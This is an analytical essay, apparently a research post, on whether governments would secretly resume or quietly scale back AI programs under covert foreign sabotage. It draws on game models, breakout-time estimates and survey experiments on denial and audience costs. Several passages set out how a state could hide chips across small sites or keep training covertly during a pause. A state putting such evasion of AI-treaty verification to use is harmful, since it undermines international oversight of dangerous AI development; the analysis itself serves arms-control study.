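A limit on training also becomes weaker over time if the supply of chips keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts six months behind and secretly resumes training at the beginning of a mutual pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which its rival stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74, which leaves the rival less time to notice and react.

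Gan treats detection as something that may happen in any month at a constant rate, so a shorter secret program is more likely to escape notice. Applying those shrinking periods to the invented numbers above gives the following expected losses from resuming, to compare with a gain of 40:

| | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge, d starting at 0.3 | 50 | 43 | 36 |
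| Silent concession, d starting at 0.45 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

The quiet concession fails within the first year, even though it began with much better detection, and the pledge fails in the second. In Gan's own example, voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend heavily on how fast computing power grows, and the quiet concession might last much longer if the Target had cut chips instead.

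A Target that was ahead in the race has another reason to reconsider its concession. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances, and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. The Target's leaders would watch their advantage disappear over the year, so G would probably rise as the Coercer approached.

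A government that conceded might not need to resume much research. In the scenario, a leader at full speed spends half its computing power on research to make models more capable. It could spend only about 0.9 percent and still avoid being overtaken, though its lead would shrink. A government could therefore announce a deep and genuine cut while secretly continuing that much research.

The debate over Plan A shows how serious the build-up could become. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. It would let the United States and China keep adding chips while they paused progress in software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion (the runaway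 process that MAIM's proponents call a recursion) could happen 25 times faster than without the deal, so that a year's progress would take about two weeks.

Plan A at least includes inspectors and a plan to destroy data centers if one side cheats. A technical review that ended one training run would not stop the Target from receiving more chips every month, and nobody would have a right to ask what they were for.

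### How easily each kind of cutback could be reversed

*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, borrows a measure from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The post recommends a target of two to three years, so that even if the estimate is bad, there would probably still be a year. It also warns that each model speeds up work on the next, so the last stretch goes fastest. A Target that halts only after building a very good model may therefore be able to build a dangerous one soon after it resumes.

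Actual restart times are uncertain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list among their open research questions how long a country would take to produce chips, build a data center or reach a particular level of capability. The times below are rough judgments:

| What the Target does | Time to reverse | What might reveal a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves chips idle | Days to weeks | Heat and electricity use |
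| Stops training but keeps the model weights | Hours to days | Very little outside the building |
| Stops research but keeps the staff | Days to weeks | Spies, leaks, new hiring |
| Dismantles hardware | Weeks if it stores the chips, months or more if it needs new ones | Deliveries, suppliers' records |
| Cancels construction | Many months to years | Building work, power lines, cooling equipment |

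**Idle chips.** A large site is hard to hide once it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. If the Coercer already knows where the site is, it can watch for a jump in electricity use. But developers use the same chips to train models, serve customers and do safety research. If the Target moved its chips from training to customer service, the site would keep drawing power, and the Coercer would see no jump when the chips went back to training.

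**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, stored as a large computer file. If the Target keeps them, it can resume where it stopped. Deleting them would be a bigger sacrifice, though no outsider could be sure that every copy was gone. The delay would also be limited, because the Target could start again from the best models whose weights are public. *AI breakout time* puts those only six to eight months behind the leading private models.

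**Staff and know-how.** Researchers who stay together can keep developing techniques on paper. Forethought describes this problem in Plan A, under which companies could study new algorithms that they were not allowed to use. A country that broke the deal could start using them all almost at once. Satellites cannot detect such work, so the Coercer would need human sources. Proposed treaties include whistleblower protections and interviews with researchers, but a Coercer that denies any involvement has to rely on spies and accidental leaks.

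**Dismantling hardware** is a serious concession if the Target destroys the chips. A few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so the Target would struggle to buy replacements unnoticed if those firms cooperated with the Coercer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centers need many other specialised components, whose suppliers may also have revealing records.

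If the Target only removes the chips, however, dismantling a large site could be the first step in hiding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that observers could still find most facilities with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts. Facilities of that size need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-meter container. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A Target could therefore divide the chips from one conspicuous site among a dozen that attract no attention, although training a single model across them would be harder.

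Deliberate concealment increases the uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s' worth of chips, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the team's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. The team is unsure of its modeling, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members had different intuitions.

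**Canceling construction** of a data center is the slowest cutback to reverse and the easiest to monitor. A new site needs land, cooling and a large electricity supply, and public satellite images already show the transmission lines that serve comparable users such as aluminum smelters. Canceling one doesn't affect the chips the Target already has, so a worried Coercer might think it too small a concession. But other cutbacks become less reliable as computing power grows, and canceling construction slows that growth. Forethought leans towards a similar arrangement for an open pause, with a ban on new computing capacity and slow progress in software.

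This suggests that a Coercer should care less about how large a concession looks than about what the Target has left. Ending a famous training run would make headlines, but the government could restart it within days. The cancellation of a building project might last for years, even if it got little press coverage.

### Reasons the Target might stay stopped

Secrecy has drawbacks for the Target too. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) formally models states that appear cooperative while secretly pursuing a hostile policy. People have to talk to each other to make and carry out any policy, and outsiders may notice. A government can reduce this risk by watching its officials and restricting what they tell each other, but this can make the policy substantially worse. A state that can't easily hide its internal workings can therefore reassure others simply by showing no signs of hostility.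 The paper illustrates this with German attempts at reassurance in July 1914, before the First World War.

A secret AI program would face the same difficulty. It could not recruit openly, and security rules might stop one team from learning what another had already tried. If concealment reduced the gain from resuming from 40 to 28, the ordinary silent concession in the example would hold, because the gain would be smaller than the expected loss of 30. Those figures are also invented, and the actual reduction would depend on where the program was. Sudden secrecy would badly disrupt an open commercial laboratory but would barely affect a military one that already worked in secret.

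The Target also has an option that the model of a secret policy does not cover. Because it never made a public promise, it can announce that the review has finished and restart openly. It loses no efficiency this way, but detection is certain, so it would do this only if it no longer feared much punishment. That could happen, since *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that technological advances may make deterrence temporary. Better security at data centers would be one example.

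A temporary cutback may nevertheless be all the Coercer wanted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the purpose of sabotage is to disable a threatening project before its owner can use it, which does not require a lasting promise. If Gan's scenario is right, a Coercer six months behind would catch up with a stopped leader in a year and then have much less to fear from a restart. It could also sabotage the next training run, so a series of short delays might serve it as well as one long concession.

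Delay is less reliable for a Coercer that mainly fears humans losing control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its computing power keeps growing, then passes through every later level of capability faster. The paper totals the danger from the lab's models while they are in use. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to this total while the lab waits and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total, because the lab spends the extra time with a more dangerous model. Sabotage that starts only once a rival's progress has become alarming could therefore come too late to help. The paper also assumes that the separate danger of making new advances rises in proportion to their speed, so going faster for a shorter time leaves it unchanged. If that danger rose more steeply, the fast catch-up after a pause could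 add risk.

The remaining reply is that governments also break public pledges. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War cases that states avoid tying their hands and make flexible commitments instead, so that they can stay out of wars they would regret. By the same reasoning, a government that publicly limited its AI program would probably reserve the right to resume for national security reasons, and its voters might accept that.

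There is evidence that public commitments bind. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007. In 78 percent of directed dyads (pairs of countries taken in one direction at a time), higher audience costs encouraged a country to stand firm. But standing firm in a dispute is different from leaving data centers unbuilt for years while a rival catches up. The result supports the existence of b but doesn't show how large it would be for an AI limit.

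In the illustration, b must be at least 10 for the public pledge to hold. If voters cared only half that much, the pledge would fail like the silent concession. Even an elaborate public agreement could easily fail for other reasons. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The Iran deal was public and included inspections, but it collapsed under political pressure.

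Public and silent limits would probably fail in different ways, though. If a government openly abandons a pledge, its rivals know the limit is gone and can respond. If it cheats in secret, rivals who find out can still point to the pledge. A Coercer that has relied on a technical review might learn of the restart only when the new model is finished, and would then have no agreement to invoke.

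## Experiments on whether denial lowers the domestic cost of yielding

The yielding condition used invented values for q, the chance that people at home blame foreign pressure for a cutback, and a, the support a leader loses if they do. Researchers can partly measure both. Kurizaki's model assumes that secrecy protects the leader, but it doesn't show whether a denial that people only half believe would protect him too. That depends on how people react to the denial.

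Political scientists study such reactions with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of a fictional news story and then answer the same questions. Historical evidence is less reliable here because, as Bloch and McManus (2024) point out in *Denying the Obvious*, leaders are most likely to deny an attack when they expect the denial to work. The historical record may therefore make denial look more effective than it is.

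### The tanker experiments

Bloch and McManus ran three experiments on representative samples of the American public. All participants read that a foreign navy had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two, and that there was evidence of which country was responsible. That country's foreign minister claimed the attack in one version and denied any involvement in the other. Participants then rated four responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war with an invasion. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

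In the main experiment, the attacker was Iran, and the only evidence was that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent. The second experiment replaced Iran with Qatar, a friendlier country, and the effect was about half again as large. The third used Iran again but added evidence from the crews, satellite images, foreign intelligence and independent reporting. The effect was less than a quarter of that in the main experiment, and it was statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the preregistered one.

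They also estimated how much of the effect came from each of three beliefs. Denial might make people less certain who was responsible, less worried that inaction would damage their country's reputation, or less insulted.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of denial on support for escalation | Share through uncertainty | Share through reputation | Share through insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
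| Iran, observers' reports | 954 | Nearly 14 points lower | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| Qatar, observers' reports | 477 | About half as large again | 60% | 23% | Smaller, but significant |
| Iran, overwhelming evidence | 492 | Less than a quarter of the first effect | Significant | Significant | Not significant |

The percentages for the third experiment are hard to compare with the others because uncertainty and the rest of denial's effect changed support for escalation in opposite directions. Once the researchers set uncertainty aside, denial seemed to make participants slightly more willing to escalate, though this result was not statistically significant. Some participants who were sure of Iran's guilt may have resented the lie.

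The evidence in an AI case would probably be weaker than in any of these stories. Sailors can recognise a warship, but few voters could judge whether sabotage caused a training run to fail, and their own government would hold most of the evidence. Bloch and McManus cite an earlier experiment by Hedgecock and Sukin, in which support for retaliation depended heavily on how certain the attacked government said it was. A Target that wanted a calm public could therefore decline to accuse anyone.

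The experiments, however, compared a flat denial with an open admission, while double silence may involve no statement at all. Bloch and McManus expect that once an attack is public, silence or a refusal to confirm or deny will calm people less than a denial, because people may take it as an admission. A Coercer that says nothing may therefore benefit less than these results suggest if the attack becomes public.

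### A similar experiment that found no effect

*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) reports a May 2022 experiment with 854 US residents. In the scenario, an explosion hits a NATO base in Poland that supplies weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin has warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the supplies continue. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts think Russia is the likely culprit but cannot rule out an accident. Whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility for the explosion made no significant difference to support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for war against Russian forces there.

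The different result may be due to the attacker's power. Bloch and McManus expect denial to make less difference when the attacker is powerful, because many people will think escalation too dangerous either way. Another possible reason is that Pischedda and Cheon reported on only two responses, both violent, while the tanker scale included condemnation and sanctions, the only responses on which denial still had a significant effect when the evidence was overwhelming. An explosion in Poland may also have felt less insulting to Americans than the sinking of American ships. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the sample was close in size to that of the main tanker experiment.

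The result is more surprising because an accident was possible, which gave people who wanted to believe the denial a reason to do so. Sabotage between the United States and China would resemble the Polish scenario in most of these respects, since the attacker would be a nuclear power, an accident would be plausible, and there would be a demand behind the attack. This resemblance is a reason to expect an effect well below 14 points.

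Unlike the tanker experiments, the Polish experiment also measured people's willingness to meet the attacker's demand. Pischedda and Cheon found that people were less willing to meet Russia's demand to stop the weapons when Russia denied responsibility. They suggest two reasons why a denied attack might persuade less. It may seem to carry little risk for the attacker, which implies that the attacker is unwilling to do anything riskier. And a government that lies about an attack may also be lying when it promises to stop. Either doubt could move the leader in the yielding condition back towards resistance.

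This result counts against deniability as a tool of coercion, but only partly against double silence. Participants knew what Russia was demanding and said whether they wanted to comply. In double silence the public never hears the demand, so the leader can comply without public consent. The leader's advisers do hear it, though, and they could have the same two doubts.

People may also ignore a denial because they are angry. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, asked 402 American adults about a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties. Intelligence and media reports pointed to an invented group. When the group had not claimed the attack, 51 percent of those who read that their own country was the victim blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34 percent of those who read about an attack abroad. Anger accounted for about a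 quarter of this gap, which disappeared when the group claimed responsibility. Each version had only about 100 readers, so the percentages are uncertain.

A failed computation kills nobody, so it would probably anger people less than a deadly attack. But the result suggests that the Target's public could become surer of the rival's guilt than the evidence justifies, while people in other countries remain unconvinced. That would help the Coercer avoid sanctions from third countries but would do little to help the Target's leader.

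### Judging a leader who backs down

The tanker experiments measured support for retaliation, but a public that is less eager for revenge will not necessarily forgive a concession. A leader under less pressure to retaliate can cut the program, or he can say nothing, repair the damage and start the next training run. Abecassis's policy exercises usually ended with the second choice, and denial might make that choice easier too.

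Experiments on backing down come closer to the question, and the best known is in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president said from the start that he would stay out, and others that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Tomz found such penalties across a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president escalated further before retreating.

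The invasion succeeded and American troops stayed at home in both versions, so the 16-point difference is the effect of breaking the threat, known as an audience cost. A government that had vowed to build the world's largest AI model might face a similar audience cost if it gave up, but Tomz's comparison does not show how much support a leader who had made no vow would lose by yielding to a foreign power.

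In an experiment published in 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that respondents penalized presidents less for backing down if the presidents explained that new information had changed their assessment. A "technical review" is an explanation of this type, since engineers can always report that they have learned something. But the experiment gave respondents no rival explanation. The Target's voters might have read for months that a foreign power was sabotaging the program, in which case the same explanation would sound like an excuse.

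Survey experiments on negotiated compromise have found that leaders can also reduce the domestic cost by proposing the compromise themselves, although the reaction depends on the audience's ideology. This suggests that timing could matter, because a government can claim the initiative if it announces a smaller program before anyone publicly demands one, but would look like it was responding to pressure if it did so a week after a foreign ultimatum.

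The most relevant evidence comes from a 2015 experiment in China. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) used a hypothetical crisis with Japan to test how Chinese leaders might retreat despite a hostile public. Leaders could threaten economic sanctions instead of using force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, accept United Nations mediation, or point to the damage that conflict would do to China's development. All four showed some promise for defusing public opposition. American military threats might make the public more hostile and a retreat harder.

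This is close to a test of capitulation cost, because leaders could justify backing down with a reason of their own but were worse off when an American threat was the visible reason. The UN option also shows that outside involvement need not be humiliating. However, Quek and Johnston studied a dispute over territory that the public already believes is China's. The public may feel less strongly about a limit on computing power, and leaders who cut back without mentioning a crisis might not need this kind of justification.

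The Target's own statements can also raise the domestic cost of yielding. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined two survey experiments with a natural event in China. They found that leaders who drew attention to a foreign provocation faced more disapproval if they then failed to act tough, whether the provocation was real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical. A Target that publicly accuses its rival of sabotage and then shrinks its program would therefore be worse off than one that kept quiet, and the Coercer's silence would do little to help its leader.

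### Whether the costs are large

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside experiments. They examined international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any such costs. Leaders avoided threats that would commit them, and the public cared more about the content of a policy than about whether it matched what the leader had said. In the few cases where audience costs had a secondary influence, the public had wanted a hard line from the start.

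Leaders who needed a way to back down usually had one. They could argue that the opponent's action was not the type they had warned against, that concessions elsewhere had removed the need to act, or that they would respond later by other means. They could defer to neutral parties. They could also say that they were following a rule and not acting under duress. Snyder and Borghard's example of this is the plebiscite in the Saar, a territory that Germany recovered in 1935. These tactics worked better if the opponent helped the leader save face. The "technical review" is therefore an old kind of excuse, one that may work even when there is no secret to keep.

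The same article gives less reason to doubt capitulation costs. Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public may punish leaders for weak policies, and that people care about national honor whether or not anyone has made a threat. Fearon likewise distinguished the loss from conceding the issue itself from the extra costs that build up during a crisis.

This is a problem for people who prefer a public pledge. If voters mostly ignore inconsistency and care about honor, then b, the cost of breaking a public pledge, will be small, while a may still be large. A leader would then have good reason to hide the pressure, and his public pledge would do little to bind him. Tomz's 16 points suggest that b is not zero. But his participants had just read about the threat, while voters judging a restarted AI program might barely remember a pledge from three years earlier.

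The two sides also disagree about which publics punish leaders for backing down. Tomz expects higher audience costs where people have good policy reasons to prefer peace. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. If Snyder and Borghard are right, a public already worried about AI, as Americans are in recent polls, might barely punish a leader for cutting a program it never wanted, even if he had once boasted about it.

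A small capitulation cost would make deniability less important. If a were below 10 in the earlier example, instead of 30, the leader would yield even in public, and hiding the pressure would only protect the Coercer from retaliation.

Experiments on backing down often leave out what happens to a leader who refuses to. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck object that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Studies of sabotage need the same comparison because, for example, a leader who yields may lose 10 points of approval, while one who resists and then loses three more training runs may lose 15.

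Party loyalty might also reduce the penalty. Earlier research had consistently found that people of all parties disapprove of leaders who put the country's credibility at risk. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this again in *Is there a Trump effect?* (2019) because they thought American politics had become polarised enough to justify it. In a divided country, a leader's opponents may call a cutback a surrender whatever the evidence, while his supporters may accept the technical explanation.

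### Leaders who answer to people who know

These experiments concern the public, which in many countries does not decide who stays in power. Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can also face audience costs if other elites can coordinate to remove them. Leaders of single-party states often depend on such elites, while a personal dictator who has filled the government with loyalists has less to fear. China is a single-party state, but power there has become more concentrated in one leader since 2008, so it is hard to say how far her argument still applies.

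Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one people cannot reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. An autocrat may therefore be able to hide a retreat from the public without the Coercer's help. It would be much harder to hide it from the security officials who investigated the failed training runs, and they may be less forgiving than the public. Marginal Revolution's *China five surveys of the day* (2018) reproduces the abstract of research in which Chinese respondents were more hawkish than dovish, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still.

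Beijing can also control how strongly the public expresses its anger. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) reconstructs the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, in which online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the reef. In his account, vivid public anger draws attention to a threat, and the state's visible management of that anger assures the other side that the threat is conditional. A government with such control could keep a suspected act of sabotage out of the news if it wanted room to concede.

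Foreign experts seem to think that secrecy makes a Chinese retreat more likely. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 international affairs specialists in several countries about a hypothetical crisis. When the scenario had governments handling the crisis behind closed doors, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After Chubb added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. Their belief could encourage Washington to prefer covert pressure, but it is not evidence of what Chinese officials would do.

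Officials who know who was responsible might still respond to a denial. Bloch and McManus expect concerns about reputation and insult to be at least as strong among elites as among the public, since elites identify closely with their country. Uncertainty would matter less to elites because they have better information. In the first tanker experiment, reputation and insult together accounted for four to five points of the 14-point effect, or about a third. That is a very rough guide to the effect on an informed official, because the three beliefs overlap and the participants were ordinary Americans.

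Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied people closer to government, using a sample of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and the attack was either cyber or armed.

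After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose to escalate, for example by answering with physical force, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Some of this gap was built into the design, because someone responding to an armed attack has fewer ways to escalate. But random choice doesn't explain all of it, because when Iranian-backed insurgents used cyber means, 54 percent of the cadets escalated, compared with the 43 percent expected if they had picked at random.

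Respondents kept their responses limited, however. If the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27 percent wanted a physical strike on Iran. If Iranian-backed insurgents did, only 7 percent wanted one, even though 71 percent of respondents given that scenario thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Acting through insurgents made people less willing to strike Iran even when they had no serious doubt about its connection to the attackers. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite work by Abramson and Baram, who found that states respond to cyberattacks in ways that save face and calm the situation even when they are highly confident who attacked them.

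The cadets' responses give mixed support to the deniability argument. They were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, and most of the reasoning in their written answers was about deterring the next one. Few mentioned political costs. The experiment didn't include the option of giving Iran something it wanted, so it provides little evidence about concessions. Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians and have never run a government. Still, a leader who planned to cut back the AI program quietly might find that his security officials preferred a covert counterattack.

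### An experiment on an AI cutback

None of these studies tests the whole argument. A better experiment would have participants read a news story about the hypothetical government's failed training runs, then say whether they approve of their leader. The story would randomly vary whether the rival admits or denies sabotage, and whether the government rebuilds the program at full size or replaces it with a smaller one after a technical review.

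The useful result is how much denial changes the choice between the two policies. These invented approval ratings show why:

| | Government cuts the program | Government rebuilds the program | Advantage of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival admits sabotage** | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| **Rival denies sabotage** | 45% | 58% | 13 points |

Denial makes the cutback 10 points more popular, but it also makes rebuilding 8 points more popular, perhaps because fewer people are demanding revenge. The leader's incentive to yield therefore improves by only two points. Measuring only the cutback's popularity would miss this and make the result look like a success for the first view. Some of the people who read about rebuilding should also learn that further runs failed, so that resisting has a downside.

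A fifth group should read about the technical review and nothing about sabotage. The difference in approval of the leader between this group and the group that read about an admission and a cutback would be a direct estimate of *a*. A sixth group could read that the rival refused to comment, which would test Bloch and McManus's expectation about silence.

If approval is close to 50 percent, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each of the four main groups, or nearly 5,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point change in the advantage of rebuilding at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an 8-point difference between just two groups would require only about 600 people in each. The Qatar experiment's 477 participants were enough to find a large effect of denial but would be far too few here.

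A month later, the researchers could tell the people who had read the denial that the rival was responsible for the sabotage and that their government had known. This would measure how much a leader loses when the cover story fails, and whether people resent the concealment more than the concession. The researchers could also ask whether the government should restart the program, because a concession is of little use to the Coercer if the public wants to reverse it once it is exposed.

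The same experiment should be run in both China and the United States. Researchers have already run parallel survey experiments in the two countries on mutual fear between rivals, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. In China, researchers might need to ask whether people approve of a policy instead of the leader, since people may not answer questions about the leader honestly.

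The most important sample would be a separate one of former officials and policy advisers, whom Chubb has shown researchers can reach. They would read a secret briefing confirming the sabotage, the rival's public denial, and the government's technical explanation. If their judgment of a leader who yielded was as harsh as it would be after an open admission, deniability would do little to help a leader whose position depended on them, however well the public took the news.

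## Which explanations for scaling back an AI program would be believed

Even if the Coercer's denial is convincing, the Target's leader still has to explain why a large AI program has visibly become a small one. If the official reason seems too minor to justify the change, people may suspect foreign pressure without having heard any evidence of it.

### Suspicion without evidence

Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, built a formal model of when people suspect a government of covert action. Earlier research mostly assumed that a government keeps its deniability as long as it hides direct evidence. Joseph and Malis argue that hiding the evidence is not enough, because people also reason from circumstances. If a government gets something that everyone knew it wanted, and seems to have done nothing to bring it about, people will suspect that it acted in secret.

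The leader in the model wants some result abroad and can pursue it by a public action, a covert action, both or neither. Some leaders have scruples that rule out covert action, and only the leader knows whether he is one of them. The audience always sees the public action and the result, but it sees a covert action only with a certain probability, which Joseph and Malis call transparency. It rewards the leader if it thinks he is more likely than not to be scrupulous, and otherwise punishes him.

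When transparency is high, no leader dares to act covertly, so the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. When it is moderate, some leaders act covertly without any cover. When it is low, the lack of evidence reassures nobody, and the audience punishes an unexplained success as if it had proof of covert action. An unscrupulous leader then has a reason to add a public action that he privately expects to be useless, so that people can credit the success to that instead. This works only if the audience doesn't know whether the public action is effective, and the public action draws attention and raises suspicion until the result comes in.

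Joseph and Malis's main case is the CIA's overthrow of the Guatemalan president Jacobo Arbenz in 1954. Frank Wisner, who ran the agency's covert operations, warned beforehand that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". While the CIA trained rebels, the Eisenhower administration denounced Arbenz at the Organization of American States and blockaded his arms shipments, although officials had earlier judged that open pressure would achieve little or even backfire. Two years later, a historian who had reviewed the published investigations found no clear evidence that American officials had plotted the invasion, and gave much of the credit to the public measures. Eisenhower may simply have been using every means he had, but Joseph and Malis reply that some of the public measures were counterproductive, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

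Joseph and Malis apply their model only to the state that intervenes, so using it for the Target, the state on the receiving end, extends their work. Here the puzzling outcome is the smaller AI program, the hidden cause is foreign pressure, and the public action is whatever the government does to account for the cut, such as appointing a review panel. The Target's leader is hiding that he gave in to foreign pressure, whereas Eisenhower was hiding something he did, but the public reasons in much the same way in both cases.

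### How much a pause gives away

In an example with invented numbers, 100 governments have large AI programs, and half of them are under secret foreign pressure. Pressure leads to a pause 60 percent of the time, so 30 of the 50 pressured governments pause. If pauses are otherwise rare, at 10 percent, only 5 of the other 50 do. An observer who knows these rates and sees a pause should conclude that there is an 86 percent chance the government was under pressure, because 30 of the 35 pauses came from pressured governments.

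If ordinary causes instead produce pauses 40 percent of the time, 20 of the unpressured governments pause. The chance that a government that paused was pressured then falls to 30 in 50, or 60 percent, even though nobody has hidden any more evidence.

The result also depends on how suspicious people were to begin with:

| Belief in foreign pressure before the pause | After the pause, if ordinary pauses are rare (10%) | After the pause, if ordinary pauses are common (40%) |
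|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% |

A drop from 86 to 60 percent is a big improvement for the leader, but it may not save him. The audience in Joseph and Malis's model punishes once it thinks guilt more likely than innocence, and a public that followed the same rule would still blame him. Under the earlier yielding condition, with its original numbers, he gave way only if the chance of blame was below one third. A public that starts at even odds can never get that low, because even if every unpressured government paused, 30 of the 80 pauses, or 38 percent, would come from pressured ones.

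A familiar explanation therefore works best on people who had little suspicion already, so the Coercer's silence is most valuable before rumors of sabotage have spread. Once half the public believes the rumors, even a very ordinary excuse no longer works.

The example treats 60 percent as a pressured government's whole chance of pausing. If the government might also pause for independent, ordinary reasons, the even-odds results become 86 and 66 percent, so the conclusion hardly changes. But the Coercer, which knows about the pressure, then has trouble telling whether it worked. If the chance of a pause from ordinary causes is 10 percent, about 16 percent of the pauses it sees would have happened anyway, and if the chance is 40 percent, about 53 percent would have. The better the Target's excuse, the less the Coercer learns from the pause, and it might wrongly conclude that sabotage works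 and use it again.

### The missiles in Turkey

A disguised concession helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It had its own Jupiter nuclear missiles in Italy and in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. On October 27 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. After that, President John F. Kennedy could not openly agree without appearing to sell out an ally under threat.

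That evening his brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from the island. He also privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters in Turkey would be gone in four or five months, but said this could not be part of any public deal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles. When Khrushchev then put the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy refused to pass it on, "since who knows where and when such letters can surface", and said it could damage his own political career.

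The Soviets had only the Kennedys' word, which they could not publicly hold them to. Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, studied the messages that the two leaders exchanged and found that both knew how tempting it was to bluff in private, yet found private messages credible. Each thought the other's private statements were closer to the truth than his public ones.

Americans heard that Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy stood firm, and that he had received only a promise not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said, "I think the other fellow just blinked." Kennedy denied a missile trade even in private conversations with former presidents Truman and Eisenhower. He told Truman that the Soviets had accepted the earlier proposal, meaning the pledge on Cuba. Joseph and Malis think the pledge was more useful than historians have recognized, because it gave Kennedy something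 to point to when people asked what he had conceded. They also suggest that his tough public statements helped as a cover story, because people had less reason to look for another explanation if the Soviets seemed to have backed down out of fear.

Kennedy made the withdrawal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey look like modernization. He waited about five months after the Cuban missile crisis and removed the Jupiters from Italy at the same time, so that the move resembled a wider rearrangement of forces. Officials explained that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would take over the job. Their account was largely true, and its only false part was the claim that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the crisis. The Jupiters stood in the open and took time to fuel, so a first strike could easily have destroyed them, and the administration had considered removing them before the crisis. A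 well-informed skeptic would have found the military case for withdrawal sound.

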